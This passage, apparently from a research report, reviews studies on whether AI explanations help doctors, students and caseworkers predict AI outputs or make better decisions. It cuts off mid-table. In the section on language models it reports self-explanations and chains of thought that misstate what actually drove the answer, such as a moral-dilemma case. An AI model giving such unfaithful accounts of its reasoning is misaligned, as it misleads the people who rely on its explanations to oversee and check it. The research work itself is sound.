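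Doctors can become more accurate just by deferring to the AI more often. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 20 patients, and the AI is right about 12 of them and the doctor about 8. If explanations lead the doctor to defer in half of each group, the doctor gains 6 correct diagnoses and loses 4. The doctor has become no better at telling good advice from bad, although the net gain of 2 looks like a benefit of understanding. If the AI is right about only 5 of the 20, the same explanations lead the doctor to gain 2.5 correct diagnoses and lose 7.5 on average, a net loss of 5. The AI's accuracy therefore affects whether an explanation appears to help, which may partly explain why the better AI in the 2025 melanoma study produced a better result.

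The order of the tests may matter as well. In both melanoma studies and the brain-tumour study, everyone saw the explanations last, after judging the same images at least once. Practice would probably make the explanations look more useful than they were, unless people were getting tired or bored. This makes the two results near zero more convincing as evidence that the explanations added little, and the positive result from 2025 less secure. Chanda and colleagues point to research in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before, but dermatologists could have become used to the AI even if they didn't remember the images. Showing explanations first to half the participants would have dealt with the problem. The studies of radiologists and of clinicians who saw biased models avoided it by assigning people to formats at random.

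The form of the explanation probably matters too, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most used heatmaps or other feature attributions. Clinicians tended to like these, but in the more careful experiments they seldom made better diagnoses with them. The reviewers found more promising results for similar cases, counterfactuals, and explanations built from medical concepts. When Cabitza and colleagues showed 16 readers similar past cases, the readers' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Three of the studies concerned prostate scans. Heatmaps and similar methods did badly in two of them, which had 10 radiologists each, while explanations based on medical concepts had positive results in the third, which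 had 7.

About two thirds of the 51 studies had 10 clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. Of those eight, the one that most strongly favoured counterfactuals had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts. Of the 34 studies that directly measured decisions, the review lists 23 as positive. These include the brain-tumour study, listed for its rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, even though nearly all of that rise came before the neurosurgeons saw a heatmap.

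Explanations that used doctors' own concepts did not guarantee a large benefit either. The two melanoma studies used such explanations and found gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points. A concept that doctors use can also be a poor reason for a diagnosis. In the 2024 study, the AI's most common reason for calling a mole harmless was "melanoma simulator", meaning roughly that the mole only looked like a melanoma, and many participants did not accept this as a reason. The AI had learned it from one dermatologist, who had used the label for most of the harmless moles in the training images.

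More detailed explanations can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer diagnoses, starting with a confidence score and progressing to maps of the tumour's location. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians found the more detailed versions harder to understand and diagnosed less accurately with them than with the simplest version of the AI.

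The findings on experience are mixed. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians who knew more about examining magnified images of skin gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely did such examinations had the highest accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added, perhaps because a list of technical features helps only people who can check for them. The 2025 study found no such link, but it measured experience in years as a dermatologist, and someone can practise for years without using the technique much. Among the radiologists, step-by-step reasoning tended to work best for both the more and the less experienced halves.

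### Asking doctors to predict the AI

These studies measured diagnoses, confidence and trust. None of the five experiments described in detail here asked doctors to predict the AI's output, and such tests seem to be rare in medicine. Ud Din and colleagues sorted the results of their 51 studies into six categories (understanding, trust, decisions, usefulness, preference and safety), none of which is prediction. Understanding comes closest, but researchers often measured it by asking clinicians how clear an explanation was, which can be misleading. One of the better studies tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output and found that they often overestimated how well they understood them. Similarly, the published results for OncoFlow include clinicians' preferences but no comprehension score.

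The 2024 melanoma study collected some of the data that a prediction test would need. In the first round, clinicians saw no AI output and chose the features that justified their own diagnoses. Chanda and colleagues compared these with the features the AI found, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). If a clinician chose two features and the AI found three, with one in common, the overlap would be 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4. The average overlap between clinicians and the AI was 0.27, almost the same as the average of 0.28 between one clinician and another.

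The clinicians were giving their own reasons, so a low score did not mean that they misunderstood the AI. To test prediction, the researchers could have asked them, after the final round, which features the AI would find in a new photograph and whether it would output "melanoma". A dermatologist who had noticed that the AI often gave "melanoma simulator" as a reason would have scored well on harmless moles, even without accepting that reason. Someone who expected the AI to reason like a good dermatologist would have scored worse.

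Asking clinicians to predict the AI's estimates might also have exposed the age-biased model. A hospital could show them pairs of patients with similar symptoms and lungs, one aged 75 and the other 85, and ask whether the AI's estimates for pneumonia would differ much. Most clinicians would presumably expect similar estimates. After seeing a few pairs in which only the older patient got a high estimate, they would have reason to suspect age was the cause, even if they didn't know about biased models and couldn't interpret a heatmap.

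A more direct way to test whether doctors use explanations is to give them false ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers did this for 10 cases. They kept the AI's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the factors and contributions in its explanation, and experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations described a plausible case. The doctors did not know the explanations were false. If doctors are as accurate and confident with false explanations as with real ones, they are probably not using the content of either. If they start to question correct doses, they are at least reading the reasons, and a hospital could ask them which reasons were wrong.

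## Language models that explain their own answers

A heatmap or a SHAP chart comes from a separate method, but a language model can explain its answer in the same reply, with little extra work. Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to read claimants' letters and recommend some claims for review. The model might write, "I recommend a review because the claimant mentions a new partner." Any caseworker can understand that sentence, but it may not be true, because the model might recommend a review just as often for letters that don't mention a partner. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by adding words that fit what came before, and that process doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches what drove the answer.

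Two kinds of self-explanation are common. In a *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step and then answers. In a *post-hoc explanation*, it answers first and then justifies the answer. Only a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model writes it first. This complicates comparisons, as in the experiment where step-by-step reasoning improved both GPT-4's diagnoses and the radiologists'.

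### Checking an explanation on changed questions

Nobody can look up the true reason for a language model's answer. Researchers can, however, check what an explanation implies about the model's other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea to free-form written explanations, in four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
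2. Another language model writes related questions that the explanation seems to cover.
3. A reader infers from the explanation how the model would answer each new question, or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The researchers put the new questions to the model and compare its answers with the reader's inferences.

For example, when asked whether it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also considers pork belly hard to find there, but when asked, it said it was not. The explanation was sensible but gave the reader a wrong idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

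Readers had to follow the explanation even if they disagreed with it. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, the reader should infer that it will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use them. Readers could use general knowledge, such as the fact that pigs are omnivores, only to fill gaps in the explanation.

Chen and colleagues gave each explanation two scores. *Precision* is the share of the reader's inferences that match the model's answers, leaving out questions that the explanation doesn't settle. *Generality* measures how varied the remaining questions are:

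generality = 1 − the average similarity between two of the questions

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader then uses that explanation to predict the model's answers to four new questions: "Can penguins fly?", "Can sparrows fly?", "Could a crow cross a river?" and "Do eagles eat fish?" The explanation doesn't imply an answer to the last question, so that question is excluded. The reader infers "yes" for the other three. If the model answers "no" for penguins and "yes" for sparrows and crows, two of the reader's three predictions are correct, so precision is two thirds.

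One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words in both, ignoring words like "can" and "a". The penguin and sparrow questions share one word, "fly", out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. Neither shares a word with the crow question. The average similarity over the three pairs is 1/9, so generality is 1 − 1/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89. Both scores are necessary because an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question could easily be precise but not very useful.

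On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chains of thought were no more precise than post-hoc explanations overall. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect a bad explanation. People's plausibility ratings can't replace the test, because they had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), although different raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.39.

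In this 2023 work, Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers could predict the answers without an explanation, but later studies did. A reader who knows that GPT-4 is usually right about birds might reach 80% without reading its reasoning.

### Predictions by 28 people and two language models

Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth added that comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered the same set of general-knowledge questions and gave both kinds of explanation. The questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, require some unstated reasoning.

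The researchers changed each question in seven ways. Four were controlled edits, and the other three were related questions written by a language model. The 28 participants were students, most of whom used language models frequently. They saw 50 of GPT-4's answers and predicted its answers to the changed questions, first without an explanation and then with one.

| Change | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
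|---|---|---|---|
| Adding facts | asking whether an animal is a good pet, after stating that it is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a key term | "car" becomes "sports car" in a question about outrunning one | 76% | 80% |
| Changing an assumption | supposing that France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Changing a quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| New question by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
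| New question by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Some of that gain may be due to practice, because everyone answered the same questions twice. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An operator who reacted the same way would feel much more confident that they understood the tool after reading its reasons, but would predict its outputs only slightly better.

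Participants did worse than chance when the change concerned an assumption, and one of their questions suggests why explanations helped so little. GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. It gave several reasons, including that the Oscars differed from pins in shape and weight and that the game would damage them. Participants then had to predict its answer if somebody modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The explanation did not indicate which reasons mattered, so participants would predict yes if they thought shape and weight were decisive and no if they thought the damage was.

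Participants also wrote down how they made their predictions. They did best when an explanation contained a rule they could apply directly to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to drop a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth repeated the test with language models as judges in place of people. The measured gains were far larger, at about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, mostly because explanations made the judges more willing to guess. The judges could decline to predict, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to guess every time. In one typical comparison, GPT-4.1 attempted 71% of the questions without explanations and 90% with them, and its overall accuracy rose from 60%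 to 78%. On the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 85% to 87%, about the same gain as the students'. The judge and the students made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them.

### Written reasons compared with highlighted evidence

An office that uses a language model could also explain the model's answers with feature attribution, by removing parts of the text and measuring how the answer changes. Hong and Roth compared this approach with self-explanations in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The 1,204 pairs of questions included some questions that could not be answered from the passage. The table shows the gain over predicting without an explanation, in percentage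 points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The same sentence and its most important word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word in the passage | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

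Highlighting a whole sentence helped much more than highlighting single words, which was useless. Rewording the highlighted evidence into smoother prose removed most of the benefit, so a delivery team should be careful about asking a second model to make that evidence more readable.

The large gain from chains of thought is harder to interpret. When GPT-5 mini read Llama's reasoning but predicted the other two models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 when it predicted Llama's. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer questions about it. In one example, GPT-5 mini predicted a model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning it read already stated that the passage did not mention such an office, which made the answer easy to predict.

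This may explain why chains of thought did much better than post-hoc explanations here but not in the general-knowledge tests, which had no passage for a longer explanation to summarise. A caseworker who already has the claimant's letter would presumably gain less from a summary of it.

### Evidence from newer models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for self-explanations. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks much closer to those of a decision tool. From a short description of a person, a model had to decide, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. The researchers paired each case with a similar one from the same data that differed in at most two facts, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five other language models then predicted the tested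 model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first.

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they correct 10 of the 30 errors in every 100 predictions, a normalised gain of a third. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The highest possible gain is below 100% because a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions cannot be perfectly predictable. The researchers estimated a ceiling of 78% for one model, which scored 36%.

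The researchers also tested whether any sensible explanation would have worked as well. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family (a line of related models, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3) that had given the same answer. The replacements were nearly as good. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the normalised gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across five families, the advantage of self-explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points and was statistically clear in each. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks, but most of the benefit came from reasoning that any capable model could supply.

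Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. One came from GPT-5.2, for a case in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model's answer was to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, its answer was to swerve, although anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted "continue" again. Of the seven subjects, moral dilemmas had the lowest normalised gain (6%) and diabetes had the highest (43%). In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did, so the explanations did not seem to conceal social bias there.

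Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for behaviour that was hard to predict. An AI agent searched models' replies, mostly to real users' requests, for something unexpected, then edited the request and ran the model repeatedly to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 was asked to explain a short piece of code that produces random whole numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

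The causes of a model's answer can be easy to miss in its own account. Karvonen and colleagues report that models which reason before answering showed many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought, and some in which the chain of thought was unfaithful. They had some success training models to predict whether a given edit would change their own answers, and this ability carried over to new kinds of request. Training models to explain their behaviour in open-ended text had weaker and more mixed results.

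Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. One tool describes the internal activity in words. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the resulting behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

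### More persuasive reasons, but no better decisions

People don't necessarily make better decisions when they can better predict a tool's outputs or when its explanations are better written. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person had a high income. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction and facts about the person. A quarter saw nothing else, and the others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot. After six practice decisions, each participant made 20 more and learned after each one whether it was correct.

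The researchers preregistered a prediction that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), so the study found neither the predicted harm nor a benefit. People followed GPT-4o more often when they saw explanations. The increase was clearest with neutral explanations (p = 0.03). Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

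A further analysis suggests why following GPT-4o more often did not help. Explanations increased reliance on the model's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones, so the extra correct and incorrect decisions can cancel out, as they can when doctors defer to an AI more often. Following the model indiscriminately might otherwise have helped, since it was right about 67–76% of the cases, depending on the task and the kind of explanation. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of overall accuracy.

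The share of people who were more accurate than GPT-4o was 30% among those who saw only the prediction, 31% among those given neutral explanations, and 23–24% among those given either of the two persuasive kinds. These differences could easily be due to chance. People took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only when the full text was on the screen.

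In this experiment, GPT-4o gave its prediction first, as instructed, so every explanation was post-hoc. Each explanation also gave only reasons for the prediction. Including facts against the prediction might have helped people notice errors, but the experiment did not test this.

A smaller set of results is consistent with this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding explanations made no further difference to accuracy (p = 0.96), and people's confidence did not match their performance. They could have scored much higher by copying the AI, which they had been told was right about 76% of the time.

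Language models may be more useful for putting another tool's explanation into words. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Martens and others in which a language model turned another model's SHAP results into short stories. People understood that model's reasoning much better from the stories than from the raw results, but the stories did not affect how often they agreed with its decisions. An office could therefore use such stories to improve its caseworkers' scores on an explanation test without changing their work.

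### Whether a useful explanation has to be faithful

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that self-explanations are often unfaithful. *Self-CTRL* (2026) counts an explanation as useful if it helps an outside reader or program predict what the model will do on related inputs. By this standard, an explanation doesn't have to describe the details of the calculation. The experienced caseworker's rule for the points tool, "late plus anything else", doesn't mention points but predicts every flag.

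The objection is that a rule can work on familiar cases and fail on others, with no sign of this in the text. If a claimant appeals, the office also has to give the reason for that claimant's flag, and a model whose explanations are informative on average may have given a false one in that case. The Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" would be hard to meet with a self-explanation that nobody had checked.

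The evidence on the two sides conflicts less than it seems to, because the studies tested different kinds of cases. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary records that differed in one or two labelled facts, and found that explanations contained real information about the model. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was surprising, and found that its causes are hard to predict from a conversation. A benefits office would mostly handle cases like those Mayne and colleagues used, but its caseworkers would most need explanations when the model's behaviour was surprising.

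The larger weakness in the favourable evidence is that the predictors were language models. They can read thousands of explanations without tiring, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that they can score well by solving the task themselves. The 28 students are the only people in these 2026 studies who had to predict a model's answers from its own explanations, and they gained 2 points. That gain is too small to justify relying on self-explanations to prepare caseworkers, though trained staff working with a short list of familiar facts might do better than students answering trivia.

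All of these studies tested models older than those in use in late 2026. The students predicted the answers of GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and Marusich and colleagues collected GPT-4o's explanations in March 2025. The newest models that Mayne and colleagues tested are about a year old, and their makers have since released GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Newer models might explain themselves better, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models and little benefit from longer reasoning. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) likewise found that larger models were no more faithful without special training. It also found that rewarding models for reasoning that made their answers predictable improved predictions on general questions by only about 2 points.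 Marusich and colleagues compared GPT-4o's explanations with those of newer models and expected similar results, but they did not repeat the experiment with people. The older results may still be relevant, because an office that has to keep claimants' letters on its own computers may well choose a small model like the three that answered questions about Wikipedia.

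## What the pooled studies show about explanations and decisions

The experiments with doctors, students and house-price estimates had mixed results on whether explanations improve decisions. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments into one average and can detect effects too small for a single experiment to detect. Different meta-analyses of AI explanations have reported a clear benefit, almost no benefit and a loss. Most of that disagreement comes from differences in what they compared.

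### Three comparisons from one set of scores

Suppose a benefits office tests its caseworkers on 100 claims with known answers. The caseworkers alone get 70 right, and the tool alone gets 90. The caseworkers get 85 right when they see the tool's output, and 86 when they also see an explanation.

| What the office wants to know | Scores compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explained tool help caseworkers? | 86 and 70 | +16 |
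| Do the explanations themselves help? | 86 and 85 | +1 |
| Do caseworkers with the explained tool beat the better of the two alone? | 86 and 90 | −4 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise a 16-point gain from "explainable AI", although 15 of those points came from the tool's output. A critic could also truthfully say that the office would get more claims right without its caseworkers. The +16 matters to an office deciding whether to introduce the tool, and the +1 to an office deciding whether to pay extra for explanations. The −4 is the accuracy lost by letting people overrule the tool, which the office may have to accept if the law requires a person to decide.

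Experiments measure performance in different ways, so meta-analyses convert each difference to a common scale, usually *Hedges' g*:

g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation × a correction for small samples

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary around the average. If it is 10 points in the benefits office, the three differences become 1.6, 0.1 and −0.4. The correction matters little except in small experiments. With two groups of ten people, it shrinks the result by about 4%. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

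Because g has no units, researchers can average results from X-ray diagnoses and hotel reviews, but it doesn't measure how many decisions changed. A g of 0.1 is a difference of half a point if caseworkers' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and two points if the standard deviation is 20.

### Most of the benefit comes from the AI's answer

An early meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), found that AI with explanations improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions made no difference. It covered only nine articles, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the analysis with 27 articles on tasks where each decision was either right or wrong.

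Compared with no help, AI with explanations improved performance by an effect size (g) of 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). Compared with AI that gave no explanation, the improvement was 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen person who sees explanations would beat a randomly chosen person without help about 64 times in 100, and would beat someone who sees only the AI's answer about 53 times in 100.

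Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's *risk of bias*, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were failing to describe how participants were divided into groups and excluding many participants from the analysis. The average benefit from explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The benefit in the low-risk studies could easily be chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

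Only four of the 33 studies in those articles had a high risk of bias, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, so their flaws did not necessarily cause the larger effects. In the comparison with no help, the studies with a low risk of bias instead reported a larger average benefit than the others (0.62 against 0.37), though this difference could also be due to chance.

The type of explanation did not clearly matter. Feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly in a direct test (p = 0.49). Compared with unexplained AI, the average effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for attributions was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the intervals for the other two are wide (−0.14 to 0.27 for examples and −0.26 to 0.21 for counterfactuals), so these results give a delivery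 team little reason to prefer attributions. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type.

An average can also hide large differences between studies. In the comparison with no help, sampling error could not account for about 86% of the variation between results, so the average of 0.52 is a poor forecast for any particular tool. In the comparison with unexplained AI, the figure was 50%. It fell to 15% when Haag removed five unusual results, though the average hardly changed. Explanations seem to have made little difference in most of these experiments, with a few exceptions in both directions.

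Haag left out 15 articles because their participants predicted the model's output instead of making their own decisions, so the result provides no evidence on whether explanations help people pass a prediction test. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, as in both melanoma studies, because practice could distort the comparison.

### When people and AI do worse than one of them alone

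Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone made the third comparison in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They collected 74 papers that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, since many experiments tested several versions of a tool or measured performance in more than one way.

People with AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64. But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by an average of 0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no human–AI synergy. Similarly, the people estimating apartment prices would have done better to copy the model.

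The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Where people were better, the pair beat them by 0.46. One team of researchers had used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for several tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
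| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust their own answer or the AI's. For example, people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling a tool that does it better. This would explain the results in the table, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

Explanations made no significant difference here either. The average shortfall was 0.25 when the AI explained its output and 0.21 when it did not. This evidence is weaker than Haag's, which compared groups within the same experiment, because the experiments with explanations may have used different tasks and tools from those without. Still, the two results agree. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. Only three of the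 106 experiments had assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

A human-AI pair that is less accurate on average may still be the better choice. If a hospital's AI is right slightly more often than its doctors but occasionally makes an error that could kill a patient, having a doctor catch those errors may justify some loss of average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point. Most of the studies measured only overall accuracy, so they could not detect such a benefit.

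The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and the pattern is much the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't measure how the AI does alone.

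This time, explanations were associated with larger gains (p = 0.002), but these were gains over people working without AI. The same comparison produced the 16 points in the benefits office. The tools that gave explanations may also have given better answers or worked on tasks that suited AI better, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. The finding therefore doesn't contradict Haag's small estimate.

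### Learning whether the decision was right

In August 2026 another group, Berger, Burton and colleagues, argued in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 result was too pessimistic because the experiments had given people so little chance to learn. They reviewed the same 74 papers and recorded how each experiment worked. Participants typically came for one session, had no practice and made about 30 decisions without finding out which were correct. Only ten of the 74 studies gave *outcome feedback*, meaning they told participants the right answer after they had decided.

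The table gives the estimated synergy with and without outcome feedback. A negative number means the pair did worse than the better of the two alone.

| Studies | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can learn how far to rely on them. If a caseworker sees that the tool's flags usually turn out wrong when the explanation mentions a change of address, she can start to question those flags. Without feedback, the same explanation may only make the flag more convincing.

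The evidence for this idea is thin, though the idea is plausible. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies tested feedback experimentally by giving it to only some participants. Studies with feedback may therefore have had better results because of their tasks, their participants or the quality of their AI. Adding other study characteristics to the analysis one at a time didn't change the direction of the effect, but this check can't rule out unrecorded differences or the combined effect of several differences.

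Berger and colleagues count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the 2024 paper lists 142 from the same data, and the difference is unexplained. The most interesting category has only 24 effect sizes, so reclassifying a few studies could change the result noticeably.

The −0.31 compares people using AI with explanations against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so it does not mean that explanations made people's decisions worse. If caseworkers' scores rose from 85 to 86 with explanations, the result would still count as negative synergy if the tool alone scored 90.

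Ahn and colleagues did vary feedback in their speed-dating experiments, and it increased people's reliance on the AI more consistently than it increased their accuracy, which is a reason for caution. Berger and colleagues accept that noisy or late feedback teaches people little. In three studies with detailed enough data, they found that people learned to follow a better AI over time only when they had informative signals.

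Many offices would struggle to provide good feedback. When a tool flags a claim, a caseworker investigates and eventually learns whether something was wrong. But the office may pay an unflagged claim and never look at it again. Caseworkers would then learn about the tool's false alarms but not the errors it missed, and could become too suspicious of flags and too relaxed about unflagged claims. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims would correct this, though it would take extra work.

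### Why an accurate explanation may add nothing

An explanation can be faithful to the tool and still be useless for the decision. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, to show why. They consider an ideal reasoner who sees all the facts of a case and knows how those facts relate to the right answer. Software calculates an explanation from the facts and the tool's output, so it has no value for that reasoner, who could already have worked out everything in it.

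Real people miss things, so an explanation can help them by drawing attention to a fact they overlooked or by showing how much a fact matters. According to the theory, this help has a limit. Suppose that 60 of the benefits office's 100 test claims contain no error. Someone who knew only this would approve all 100 and be right 60 times. Suppose also that an ideal reasoner with the full files would be right 92 times, since some errors leave no trace in a file. Using the information in the files could then add at most 32 correct decisions. Caseworkers with the tool's output already get 85 right, so even the best possible explanation could add only 7, and the office's explanations added 1.

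This calculation assumes the caseworkers can see everything the tool can. If the tool also used tax records they could not open, an explanation such as "undeclared income in March" would give them a new fact, and even an ideal reasoner could benefit from it.

Guo and colleagues estimated these quantities for two earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were poor at this alone, so they had a lot of room to improve, and the explanations contained a useful part of the information their own judgements lacked. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with heatmaps that highlighted important words and by 8 with examples of similar reviews.

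In the other study, participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, which most people can do by reading the review. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected, and none of the four types improved accuracy by more than about 1 point. One type made people slightly worse at judging the beer reviews. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers could have predicted this by analysing people's unaided answers before running the full experiment.

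Heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy on the hotel task, by 7 points, and the interval for that gain (3 to 10 points) overlaps the one for real heatmaps (7 to 13). Much of the gain from real heatmaps may therefore have had nothing to do with which words they highlighted. Perhaps any display of apparent evidence led people to defer to the AI more often, as explanations may have done with some doctors.

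### Arguments that people can check

If explanations help only when they supply something people lack and can use, their value should vary with the task. The explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had no effect on accuracy on visual puzzles, but the study also included a test with the opposite result. In that test, 80 students each answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. All of them saw an AI's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. The researchers divided the students into four groups of 20, three of which saw more than the answer.

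| What students saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
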